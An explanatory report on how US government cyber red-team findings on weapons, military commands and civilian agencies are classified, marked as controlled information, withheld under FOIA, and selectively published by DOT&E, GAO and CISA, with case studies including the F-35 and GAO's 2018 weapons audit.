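# Classification and Public Reporting of Government Cyber Red-Team Results

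## What a government red team reports, and the rules on who may read it

A red team is a group of testers with permission to attack a system as a real adversary would, to measure its defenses. Government red teams in the United States break into weapons, military networks and the computers of civilian agencies. They also break into power, water and other critical infrastructure when the operators ask them to. The teams write reports on what they did, but only part of this writing becomes public. It may appear as a test summary that names the weapon, an audit that pools many tests without giving names, an account of a single break-in that doesn't name the victim, or an old report with passages blacked out.

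A finding from fiscal year 2018 shows how far the versions can differ. A red team got into the network of one military command. A separate team, playing the same adversary, then used that foothold to attack a different command through the trust relationships (standing permissions between networks) that the commands use to support each other. The Pentagon test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), described the episode in two sentences in the cybersecurity chapter of its public annual report for that year and named neither command. A table at the end of the chapter lists the year's assessments and names Africa Command, Indo-Pacific Command and others, but outside readers cannot match any of them to the finding.

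The test office offers classified detail on each topic in the chapter, so a congressional committee aide with a security clearance and a need for the information in her work could ask for more. She would presumably learn which commands they were, which missions were at risk and whether the repair held. The program manager responsible for the connection also needs to know the accounts, machines and settings, because he cannot close the route without them. The two fuller versions are not public, so this account of them is inferred from what each reader has to do.

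### What a full report contains

The Justice Department's *Protecting Vulnerability Assessments Through Application of Exemption Two* (1989) describes vulnerability assessments as documents that identify an institution's most sensitive assets, single out the ones most open to harm, and commonly describe the security measures and countermeasures for each weakness. A red-team report adds an account of an actual attack. The table rates the usual parts of such a report by their value to an attacker and to an overseer (a legislator, auditor or senior official). The ratings are a judgment and have no legal standing.

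| Part of the report | Value to an attacker | Value to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | High, when joined to a weakness that is still open | High: without a name there is nobody to question and no budget to change |
| Route in | High until someone closes it | Moderate: the type of route is enough, such as a stolen password |
| Tools and techniques | Moderate: a method that worked once may work elsewhere | Low, apart from how much skill the attack took |
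| Vulnerabilities | Very high | Moderate: their number, severity and age |
| Objectives reached | Moderate: a guide to what an intruder could hope for | Very high: the effect on the mission |
| Whether defenders noticed | Moderate: a sign that an intruder could work undisturbed | Very high: a measure of the staff as well as the equipment |
| Fixes | High while any are missing, low once testers have verified them | Very high |

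Whether a red-team finding is safe to publish depends largely on its level of detail. The Pentagon test office wrote in the same 2018 chapter that its red teams prefer stolen credentials to software flaws, and that unsophisticated attack techniques too often put missions at risk. Both statements help overseers decide where money should go, and neither tells a competent attacker anything new. The office itself noted that commercially available information supported the same conclusion about credentials. Identifying the exact account a team stole and its server could help an attacker, and an overseer has little use for that detail.

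Timing also matters. In another case from that year, an assessment of a major command found several vulnerabilities that could have impaired its missions. The commanders themselves reported this to senior Pentagon leaders, and within 60 days they had fixed every fault and the assessors had verified the repairs. Publishing that history does little harm, and it gives an overseer nearly everything she would want to know except the command's name. The chapter also describes a serious set of combined cyber and physical weaknesses at an unnamed place, where the leadership had taken immediate steps but independent verification was still to come. The public text reasonably omits which weaknesses these were, but without that information a reader cannot ask a year later whether the verification took place.

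In 1989, Justice Department officials counted vulnerability assessments among the most sensitive records that agencies hold, because an assessment collects in one document what an attacker would otherwise have to gather piece by piece. That reasoning supports protecting the document as a whole more strongly than it supports withholding every sentence in it. The same officials reminded agencies of their duty to release any non-sensitive parts they could reasonably separate out.

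### Classified information

The government classifies information when its release could damage national security. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an official to classify a red-team finding only if four conditions hold. First, the official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, and officials who receive it by designation or written delegation. Second, the government must own or control the information or have produced it. Third, the information must fall into one of eight categories. Fourth, the official must determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The expected severity sets the level, which is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

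Section 1.4(g) is the category that best fits red-team work. It covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructure, projects, plans and protective services where these bear on national security. A flaw in a missile's guidance computer easily qualifies, and weapons systems also have their own category. Flaws in a small civilian agency's payroll software probably don't qualify, because they lack a link to national security. Such findings mostly depend on the weaker protections described later.

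Several provisions encourage openness. An official in significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. Each classified document must show which portions are classified and which are not. If only a small part of a document is secret, the classifier must, whenever practicable, move that part to a classified addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. This rule provides the legal basis for issuing two reports on the same work, a full one for restricted readers and a shorter one for the public. Classification also expires. If the official cannot set an earlier date, it lasts ten years by default, or up to 25 if the sensitivity of the information requires it. A finding from 2018 would therefore ordinarily lose its protection in 2028, although someone would still have to publish it.

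Section 1.7(a) forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. Nearly all red-team results embarrass someone, but the ban applies only if that is why the official classified them. Suppose that a team enters a weapons network through a password that nobody had changed since delivery. The password is both a vulnerability under section 1.4(g) and an administrative error, so an official who classifies the finding can truthfully cite the vulnerability. To show that the official meant to hide the error, a critic would need evidence of motive, and usually the document too. The order invites authorized holders of the information to challenge a classification they believe in good faith is improper, and it protects them from retribution. Other citizens have to file a request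 for the record instead.

Anyone who extracts or summarizes classified material must respect the original classification decision and carry its markings into the new document. Each passage in a summary of a classified red-team report therefore keeps the restrictions of the material it draws on, unless an official with authority over the information lifts them.

In section 1.7(e), which covers compilation, Obama allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not otherwise reveal. Suppose one public document states that a certain radio failed a security test, another lists the ships that carry the radio, and a third gives the date on which a replacement will arrive. An official could classify a table that combines the three,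 because an adversary could learn from it which ships are open to attack and until when, and could not learn that from any single document.

The order's standard is narrower than the common compilation argument that harmless facts become sensitive in bulk. The official has to find a specific association between the facts, and that association has to threaten identifiable or describable damage. The 2018 chapter, for example, prints an anonymous finding a few pages from a list of the commands tested. Together, they narrow down which command the finding could describe but don't identify it, so a classification on this ground would be hard to defend. The compilation argument came back into use in 2026 in connection with that year's restrictions.

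Obama's order remains in force in late 2026. Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in a version current to February 2026, still defines classified information by reference to it. On September 28, 2026, the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued further guidance on classification markings.

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Executive Order 13556 created the CUI system in 2010 to replace various agency labels such as "For Official Use Only", and part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the working rules. Both are in force. ISOO (2026) revised its guidance for agencies under them on September 2, in Notice 2026-07.

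The category that matters most for red-team results is the National Archives' *Information Systems Vulnerability Information*, which covers information that, without protection, "could result in adverse effects to information systems". Its legal basis is two provisions of the federal information security statute. The National Archives describes a separate version for the Department of Homeland Security in more detail. That version covers data that reveal the infrastructure behind servers and networks, the names and versions of applications, and methods of access.

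The test for classification is stricter. An official who classifies information must identify or describe damage to the nation, while the CUI category requires only a possible adverse effect on a computer system, which almost any sentence in a red-team report could have. Practice seems to have widened this gap. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recalled in CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* that when he was a contractor, the general guidance was to mark a document as CUI when in doubt, which is the reverse of the rule for classified information. In Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026), an article on the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy reported that small firms see CUI "overmarked, inconsistently marked,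 or improperly flowed down", and that the Pentagon had in some cases treated publicly available information as CUI. These firms pay for compliance, so they have an interest in a smaller category. But several audits, including one by the Pentagon's own inspector general in 2026, also found pervasive failures to mark CUI properly.

A CUI mark restricts how the government and its contractors handle a document. The mark alone is not a legal ground for refusing a citizen's request, as the National Archives has repeatedly emphasized, according to CBS News. To refuse, an agency needs an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act.

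### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may request a record from an executive agency, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. If one does, the agency must still release any parts it can reasonably separate. Since a 2016 amendment, it generally must also foresee actual harm from disclosure before it can withhold anything. The act's protection for unclassified red-team reports has changed considerably, with the main shift coming in a case about explosives.

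For three decades agencies could easily withhold records under Exemption 2, which covers those "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In *Crooker v. ATF* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington read it to protect any predominantly internal record whose release would significantly risk circumvention of the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2". In 1989 the Justice Department told agencies to apply it to vulnerability assessments, and gave federal agencies' computer security plans as a prime example.

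Then Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound, asked the Navy for maps and data on safe distances around the explosives stored at a local base. The Navy refused under High 2, saying that disclosure would threaten the base and its neighbors. On March 7, 2011, the Supreme Court ruled against the Navy by eight votes to one. The Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* (2011) explains the Court's reasoning that the key word in the exemption is "personnel", so it covers only records about employee relations and human resources. The justices acknowledged that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy and pointed out that the government could ask Congress for relief. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Navy still never released all the records Milner wanted.

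*Milner* took away the exemption that had fitted red-team reports best. The Justice Department went through the alternatives for its agencies, and they fit unevenly:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. An agency may even classify a record after the request arrives, though Obama's order then requires a document-by-document decision with the personal participation, or under the direction, of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official.
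- Exemption 3 protects what another statute shields from release.
- Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information from outside the government. It could matter where a private utility hands over plans of its network.
- Exemption 7 protects certain records compiled for law enforcement purposes, including techniques whose disclosure could help people evade the law (7(E)) and information that could endanger someone's life or physical safety (7(F)).

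Exemption 7 covers only records compiled for "law enforcement purposes", and a test of a military network does not look like law enforcement. Justice Alito argued in a separate opinion in *Milner* that the phrase also covers preventive security work. Many red-team reports would qualify under that reading, but no other justice joined his opinion.

Congress soon gave the Pentagon a firmer basis through Exemption 3. On December 31, 2011, less than ten months after *Milner*, section 130e of title 10 became law, the U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information*. It allows the Secretary of Defense to withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure, if their exploitation would likely cause significant disruption or damage to its operations, property or facilities. The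 definition expressly includes vulnerability assessments prepared by or for the Department of Defense. (The department has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025; the statute keeps the older name.)

To use this power, the Secretary must determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in withholding, and must state the basis. Anyone may request these determinations, even when the report itself is withheld. The definition excludes vulnerabilities whose exploitation would cause only minor trouble, and civilian agencies cannot use the section. The section was still in the code, with these limits, on August 13, 2026. *Exemption of Information on Military Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2018), a piece of draft legislation, would have extended it to military tactics and rules of engagement, but the current text contains no such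 addition. In late June 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress a proposal for a separate exemption covering CUI on national defense vulnerabilities wherever the military concludes that the harm from release outweighs the public interest. CBS News observed that this would make an administrative marking one of the central grounds for refusing a request.

### The three publishers

Three bodies produce most of the public record, and they stand in different relations to the tests and to the people tested.

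The Pentagon test office serves the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and the law requires it to report to them annually. It mostly oversees and commissions tests, and the red teams come largely from the military services. In fiscal year 2018 the office monitored more than 70 cybersecurity tests across 38 acquisition programs and provided resources for 54 further events with commands and services. One Army red team took part in more than 200 events that year. The services ultimately decide what counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to the office's former acting director, whom House Oversight Democrats (2022) quoted in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. The Army, Navy or Air Force can therefore restrict the published results of tests on weapons it is buying. Congress and government personnel still receive a CUI version, but the public does not, and neither does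 anyone outside government who might have advised a legislator.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit agency, and it generally starts an audit because a committee requests it or a law requires it. On weapons, its auditors mainly review tests that other people ran. They read the reports, interview the testers and program officials, and look for patterns across systems. The audited department cannot veto GAO's conclusions, but it controls the underlying information and reviews drafts for classified and controlled material. GAO then leaves that material out of the public text or moves it to a restricted version. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GAO because GAO belongs to the legislative branch.

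The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has its own red teams, which test civilian agencies and those infrastructure operators that ask for help. The tests are primarily for the benefit of the tested organization, which receives the full findings. CISA later turns some of the tests into public advisories for other defenders, without naming the tested organization. It prepares each advisory in coordination with that organization, which therefore has informal influence over the text. Private operators probably have the most influence, because they volunteered for the test and could decline the next one.

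## Test summaries that name the system: the Pentagon's annual report

The Pentagon test office's annual report comes closer than any other public document on government red-team work to identifying which system failed. The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers October 2024 to September 2025 and is more than 370 pages long. It contains separate articles on several dozen named programs, from an Army truck to a new class of nuclear submarine. Many of the articles are only two or three pages long, and cyber testing often takes up no more than a paragraph or two.

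### The duty to report

Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile in January 2026, requires the office's director to summarize each year's operational tests, in which military personnel use a system under conditions close to combat. The director must send the report simultaneously to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and Congress by January 31. A companion section, also on CustomsMobile, requires the director to describe the status of testing for each program covered, which helps explain why the report is organized by program. According to the office's own announcement (2026), it submitted the 2025 edition on March 13, 2026, six weeks after the deadline.

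According to CustomsMobile's notes on the section, Congress in 1994 required an unclassified version whenever the director submitted a classified one. That wording didn't address material that is unclassified but controlled (CUI), which mattered when the office produced a controlled edition for fiscal 2021. Under a 2022 amendment, according to CounselStack, another legal reference site, Congress must also receive a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The amendment doesn't mention the public, but the office has little reason to withhold a version that carries no controls.

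The reporting duty was once set to end after January 31, 2021, according to an earlier text reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 139. Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, but the current text sets no end date. On July 27, 2026, the office's website listed an edition for every fiscal year from 2000 to 2025, although the 2026 restrictions have made access to them uncertain.

The director has some independence in writing the report. The 1994 law allows the director to give views to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. The President may remove the director but must then tell both houses of Congress why, according to the statute on GovInfo, the government's publications site. The director must ask the service secretaries for comments to include in the report, but may publish without them if they come late, under a 2019 change described in Wifcon's *Modification of Director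 of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*. Each secretary may also send Congress a separate report within 45 days, under another provision on GovInfo.

### From test to public article

The Navy's Infrared Search and Track pod hangs under an F/A-18 fighter and detects other aircraft by their heat. The Navy flew its operational tests between April and September 2024 and ran a cyber test on the ground in November, under plans that the test office had approved. In February 2025 the office issued a classified report on the results. The Navy decided in June 2025 to start full-rate production. The 2025 edition of the annual report, which includes a public article on the pod, came out in March 2026, sixteen months after the cyber test.

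Only the classified report bears on the decision to buy. According to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the law, the department cannot take a major program beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on its tests and Congress has received the report. The Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees all receive this report in identical form. Committee members and cleared aides could therefore study the pod's full results before the production decision, while the public article came nine months after that decision.

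The office has to draft the public article without the classified details, and reviewers then check the draft for other sensitive material, including whatever the services count as CUI. Drafts stay inside the government and the finished articles don't mark deletions, so an outsider cannot tell how much a reviewer removed.

The 2025 article on the pod reports the result of its cyber test in one sentence, which states that installing the pod adds no cyber risk to the aircraft. The office refers readers to the classified report for details. The article gives much more detail about reliability. The pod ran for an average of 4 hours between failures at first and 12 hours after two software updates, but the requirement was 40 hours.

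Nearly all program articles have the same structure. The office first describes the system and its history, then explains under "test adequacy" which tests took place, when, and whether they were good enough to support a judgment. It then rates performance under three headings: effectiveness (whether the system can do its job), suitability (mainly whether it is reliable and ready for use) and survivability (whether it can keep working under attack, including cyberattack). The office ends with recommendations and marks those it has made before.

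The articles vary in how much they disclose about cyber testing. The test office assessed the cyber survivability of the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar plane, in June 2024, but the 2025 article doesn't give the result, which is in a classified report. It does describe the test plan for the next software version, in which testers first look for weaknesses with the cooperation of the people who run the system, and a red team then attacks it.

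The Navy has equipped the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, to clear mines. The office reported that the Navy had deferred a cyber evaluation of the ship planned for fiscal 2024 because the equipment was unavailable, though the office did accept some data from the Naval Sea Systems Command. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the ship, together with other mine-clearing forces, could replace the older minesweepers in the Middle East. A legislator could question the Navy about deferring the evaluation and then certifying the ship, and neither fact would help anyone attack it.

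### One program over time: the F-35

Following one program from edition to edition shows more than any single article can. The F-35 fighter is a good example because the program is large (the U.S. services alone had received 812 aircraft by the end of September 2025) and because its testers have repeatedly raised the same cyber problems.

*F-35 Lightning II*, an article in the 2025 edition of the test office's report, states that testers carried out only three of the nine events in the year's cyber test plan. The cyber test team had lost many of its people, and the program office's funding priorities had further limited testing. The only aircraft the program had made available for cyber tests were permanently grounded ones that its developers were using for software work, and a cyber test can disrupt the aircraft it runs on. The program has since set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber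 testing, but the transfer ran late.

According to the article, the program has made progress in fixing many cyber deficiencies, and the year's tests found more. The office did not say how many there were, which components they affected or how severe they were. It gave more detail about ordinary software faults, reporting that testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one software version, six of them in the most severe category. Since the office was willing to publish this bad news about the F-35, its vagueness seems specific to cyber flaws.

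The table below combines this article with the cyber chapters of three earlier editions, *Cybersecurity* (2018) and *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* (2022 and 2023). It leaves out the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions, including the controlled edition for 2021. A dash means that none of these four texts gives the item, though that year's F-35 article may.

| Fiscal year | Cyber testing | Public result | Cyber recommendations |
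|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | F-35 listed among 38 programs that completed operational cyber tests | — | — |
| 2022 | Specialist cyber operators supported testing; a cyber risk assessment began | — | Test in more depth; correct known flaws and verify the corrections |
| 2023 | Specialists supported further testing; the initial operational test ended in September | — | Same |
| 2024 | Testers assessed how the supply chain refurbishes replacement parts | — | Same |
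| 2025 | Nine events planned, three carried out | Many flaws fixed, more found | Same, marked as repeated from 2022–2024 |

The last column is probably the most useful to an overseer. The office made the same two requests in four successive editions. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in the middle of that period, in March 2024. One of the requests concerns ALIS, the computer system that manages F-35 maintenance, which the program is replacing with a system called ODIN. The office wants the program to verify that it has corrected the flaws in ALIS before it moves the software to ODIN, presumably because any remaining flaws would move with it.

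The risk assessment in the 2022 row is also slow. It is meant to help the program decide which aircraft components most need protection. The first phase started in the summer of 2022, and three years later the office still said it was about to be completed.

But even a reader with every edition could not tell whether the flaws that testers found in 2025 were new to the aircraft or had been there undetected for years, or whether the corrected flaws were the dangerous ones. These are the most important questions, and an aide with a clearance could look for the answers in the classified reports, using the public articles to decide which years and systems to ask about.

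### When there is no result to publish

The test office also reports when it doesn't know the answer. Its *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, in the 2025 edition, covers a group of systems that U.S. Cyber Command is assembling to plan, rehearse and conduct cyber operations. They include a data platform, a command-and-control system, a training environment and the infrastructure from which cyber forces operate. Cyber Command intends them to work together, so the main question is whether the combined system can keep working while an adversary attacks it.

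No one tested the architecture as a whole in fiscal 2024 or 2025. The office therefore wrote only, under "survivability", that the data were insufficient to evaluate the architecture's resilience to cyberattack. It also found the data insufficient to evaluate effectiveness and suitability. The office repeated its recommendations from 2023 and 2024, including a regular schedule of operational tests.

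The finding applies to the architecture as a whole. The article reports that some of its parts underwent cyber resilience tests during the year but omits the results.

Congress gains much more from this disclosure than an adversary does. The services keep putting new capabilities into use after what the office calls insufficient testing, and legislators can ask why without access to classified information. An adversary learns that the defenses of an important military system haven't been fully tested, which is a reason to withhold even this much. But the article doesn't identify any weakness or route into the system, and a capable adversary is unlikely to wait for the Pentagon to test the system before probing it. If the office published nothing when it lacked data, readers might mistake the silence for a clean result.

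### Why the articles don't support a ranking

The test office's totals could encourage readers to use the articles to rank programs by security. Of the 12 systems whose survivability it judged in fiscal 2025, the office found six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, and it attributed the failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had passed.

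The rise from 30 to 50 percent may reflect real improvement, but the systems are few and differ from year to year. If two of the six successes had been failures, the rate would have been 33 percent. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, so a system can fail for reasons other than cyberattack. The summary doesn't name the 12 systems. A reader could look for their verdicts in the individual articles, but for some systems, such as the E-2D, the verdict appears only in a classified report.

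The depth of testing also varies a great deal. The office reported that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems in its 2025 evaluations. A program that keeps testers away from its most sensitive parts may have fewer known flaws than one that lets them attack everything. The public text is therefore more useful for tracking one program's progress than for comparing programs, and even progress is hard to judge if testers' access changed between evaluations.

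Counts of flaws have the same weakness. For fiscal 2013 the office reported 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems, an average of about 12 per system, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The total doesn't distinguish a flaw that could stop a missile launch from one that would only inconvenience a clerk. A more useful figure from that year is that developmental testing could have found about 90 percent of the vulnerabilities before the systems reached operational tests. Managers can act on that figure by having programs look for flaws earlier, and it reveals nothing about any particular system.

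### The article on command exercises

The annual report also has an article on assessments of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function such as nuclear deterrence. Congress set up the assessment program in fiscal 2003 and directed the test office to run it during major exercises. Red teams attack the networks a command relies on while its staff try to continue their mission. The office names the commands that took part but pools most of the results.

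The office still states some pooled findings bluntly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the office reported in one earlier edition that at least one mission in each of 16 exercises was at high risk from even the least experienced attackers. The table covers four editions. Its totals for 2023 and 2025 are sums of the events that the office lists by type.

| Fiscal year | Events | A pooled finding |
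|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | Simple attack techniques too often put missions at risk |
| 2022 | 49 | In at least two commands, red teams with network access could not get further |
| 2023 | 50 | Most outer defenses worked, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded |
| 2025 | 72 | Assessors often saw gaps in incident reporting and response |

The totals measure activity, and the office has changed what it counts. The 2025 figure includes six long-running campaigns, a category missing from the 2023 list even though such campaigns also took place that year. The numbers can also be inconsistent within one edition. The test office described the number of cyber tests on acquisition programs in 2018 as both "nearly 70" and "more than 70" on the same page.

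The 2025 edition still carries the article, on pages 293 to 299, and the article still ends with a list of events by command, again without results. The list shows, for example, that Indo-Pacific Command took part in four assessments during exercises and Africa Command in one. A reader might infer priorities from these counts, but not which command has the better defenses.

The main change since 2023 is that the test office says less about the attacks themselves. The earlier edition described how far red teams usually got, both at the perimeter and inside it. The corresponding part of the 2025 article deals mostly with weaknesses in how commands share intelligence, report incidents and deploy their defenders. These weaknesses are real, and describing them is safer than describing a successful attack. However, a legislator would find no comparable statement there about whether red teams still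 generally succeeded once they were inside.

The rule against naming commands also has exceptions, which tend to be flattering. The test office credited Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, with measurable improvements in its cyber defenses during a 2025 exercise. It also said that Navy ships had become better at reporting cyber incidents. The office is usually less specific about where it found bad results. Teams that tested physical security found serious weaknesses at "multiple" facilities, and a long assessment of Air Force research networks found exposed data within "a specific Air Force complex".

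The office doesn't explain why it names weapons but not commands. One plausible reason is that commands run live operations, so publishing a weakness could point an enemy to a network that American forces are relying on. Another is that the office needs the commands' cooperation. In 2022 it complained that exercises seldom permitted realistic cyber effects and that commanders put their training goals ahead of a realistic threat. Commanders who expected their failures to be published might allow even less. But managers of weapons programs can also restrict what testers access, and the office names their programs anyway, which weakens this second explanation.

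Without names, readers have to rely on the overall trend, which is hard to interpret because either stronger defenses or weaker red teams would make attacks less successful. In 2018 the office noticed that red teams were taking longer to reach their objectives, which it attributed partly to better defenses and partly to a lack of time to prepare the attacks. In 2022 and 2023 it reported that experienced red-team members were leaving for better-paid private jobs. In 2025 it again observed that red teams found it harder to gain and keep access to networks, and in the same sentence it asked for more resources for them.

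## Audits that pool results without names: the Government Accountability Office

The Pentagon test office names the weapons it tests but publishes very little about their cyber flaws. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a GAO report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes flaws in more detail but does not name the weapons. For example, it reports that testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, but not what kind of weapon the password protected. GAO pooled tests of many weapons and concluded that nearly all the major programs tested between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities.

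### How the auditors built the 2018 report

The audit ran from July 2017 to October 2018. For the findings on vulnerabilities, the auditors read cyber assessment reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon had tested between 2012 and 2017. The selection included at least one program from each military service and different types of weapon, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. The auditors also interviewed the military's test organizations, the National Security Agency, outside experts and officials at nine program offices, which manage the development and purchase of weapons.

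GAO chose the nine offices to cover every service, several domains of warfare, and programs with many connections to other weapons. It calls this a purposeful sample, which means auditors picked the cases for what they could illustrate, so the results don't generalize to other programs.

GAO published neither the names of the nine offices nor a list of the test reports, and its appendix on methods doesn't give the number of reports. These omissions make the main finding hard to check. "Nearly all" refers to every major program that went through operational testing in six years, but the auditors read reports on a selection. They also cited other evidence. The Pentagon test office wrote in its 2017 annual report that tests consistently discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the department's networks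 in 2013. The finding is therefore probably right, but readers cannot tell how many programs it covers or in how many of them testers found no such vulnerabilities.

GAO made no recommendations in this report, its first on the subject. It promised Congress a classified briefing on the findings.

### What GAO printed and what it removed

The incidents are much more specific than anything in the test office's program articles. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

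Much of this took little skill. Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so the testers looked the password up on the Internet. In some cases a simple scan shut down parts of a system, and one team had to stop its test after a scan over safety concerns. On another system, earlier assessors had identified 20 vulnerabilities and the program had corrected one. The next team used uncorrected flaws to take control. Program officials told the auditors that they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

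System operators often did not notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one system, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a different system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system regularly crashed on its own.

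The one-hour case shows how GAO protected the weapons. GAO gave the size of the team and the two times but left out the service, the kind of weapon, the year, the route in and the functions the team could control. It uses the term "weapon system" for aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites, and words such as "operators" and "terminals" fit many of them. GAO acknowledged that it had been "deliberately vague" in places and had dropped details that might identify a system.

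GAO also reported the incidents separately, so a reader cannot tell whether the system whose password was guessed in nine seconds is the one whose alarm was always red. Listing all of one weapon's faults together might have identified it even without a name. The diagrams depict a fictitious weapon. For attacks with real names and dates, GAO used cases that were already public, such as the 2014 theft of government personnel files, in which the intruders stayed in the network for at least 14 months.

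Someone who took part in one of the tests would presumably recognize it in the text. A foreign intelligence service with good sources might too, but it would then learn little it didn't already know.

Some of the most memorable details are weak evidence. A Pentagon test official told the auditors that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on an attack. Against such an adversary, a password that lasts a few days is hardly better than one that lasts a few hours. GAO kept the nine-second figure to show how easily the team got in, and explained in a footnote that it did not measure overall security.

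### What pooling costs

Legislators should be able to question a program that had fixed only one flaw in 20, but a legislator who reads the public report cannot tell whom to ask. She would need the classified briefing even to learn whether the weapon belonged to the Army or the Navy. In the test office's annual report, by contrast, she can see that the F-35 program keeps receiving the same cyber recommendations.

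Anonymity also makes it easy for managers to assume that the report is about somebody else. GAO correctly cautioned that its examples do not apply to all weapons, but its auditors had met many program officials who believed their systems were secure, including some whose programs had never had a cyber assessment. Others dismissed their own test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an adversary would have. The test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected that objection, pointing out that real adversaries don't share the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps a team imitate a more capable attacker. Officials who dismiss their own test results are unlikely to treat anonymous results from another program as a warning.

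Readers also cannot check whether the incidents are typical. The auditors selected them and described their frequency with words such as "multiple" and "some", so default passwords might have turned up in three reports or in thirty. GAO did note that some programs did better. One weapon kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or outsiders with physical access. It would have helped if GAO had stated how many test reports it read and in how many of them the operators missed the intrusion. With a reasonably large number of reports, these counts would probably not have identified anyone.

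The selection may make the weapons look worse than they were, but the limits on testing had the opposite effect. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Another team could not attack the contractor's corporate networks, although the weapon used them. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and looked for the easiest way in, so they left other flaws unexamined. GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities known to the Pentagon were likely a fraction of the total.

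GAO had several reasons for leaving out the names despite these drawbacks. Vulnerabilities of specific weapons are classified, so it could not have named the weapons in an unclassified report. The test results also showed a weapon's condition only at the time of the test, and a program might have fixed a flaw before the weapon entered service. If the report had named the weapon, readers could have kept believing in a flaw that no longer existed, though GAO did not make this last point itself. GAO also accepted the Pentagon's concern about espionage, since adversaries who understand a weapon's vulnerabilities have more ways to attack it.

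GAO also reported that secrecy causes problems inside the Pentagon. Flaws in weapons already in service are typically classified Top Secret or higher. Officials from one heavily connected program told GAO that they could not find out about vulnerabilities in the systems it connects to. Some operators and defenders lacked the clearances to read about threats to their own equipment. Some experts said that designers could repeat a flawed design because nobody had told them that it had failed elsewhere. All of these people can read a public report. They won't learn from it which neighboring system is weak, but they can learn to change default passwords, encrypt internal communications and read the logs. This benefit, which doesn't require naming any system, is probably the best argument for pooled publication.

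### Paired reports: the same audit in two versions

For civilian agencies, by contrast, GAO names the agency and divides the results between a public report and a restricted one. Its auditors also do the technical work themselves, examining the network and testing the controls meant to keep intruders out. This inspection is not a red-team attack, but it produces the same kind of sensitive finding.

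GAO's *Information Security* (2016) examined seven systems at the Food and Drug Administration, which holds drug companies' trade secrets, and found 87 weaknesses. A restricted report contains 166 technical recommendations for fixing them, and the public report contains 15 about management, such as training security staff and updating the plan for handling intrusions.

A table in the public version sorts the 87 weaknesses by type: 58 in access controls, 23 in the configuration of hardware and software, five in contingency planning and one in the disposal of tapes and disks. GAO wrote that the FDA had not always adequately protected the boundaries of its network or encrypted sensitive data, but did not identify which boundaries or data. Some of the public recommendations also omit names, including one that tells the agency to complete a risk assessment for "one FDA system".

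The public half still contains much that an overseer can use. On the seven systems, 183 of 611 planned repairs were overdue, including 102 that were due in 2013 or earlier. The FDA had still not dealt with two high-risk weaknesses that its inspector general identified in 2006 and 2007. FDA staff told the auditors that because the agency had so many open repairs (1,265 in early 2015), they went for the "low-hanging fruit", closing many items instead of concentrating on the dangerous ones. A legislator could challenge that policy in an open hearing without helping anyone break into the systems.

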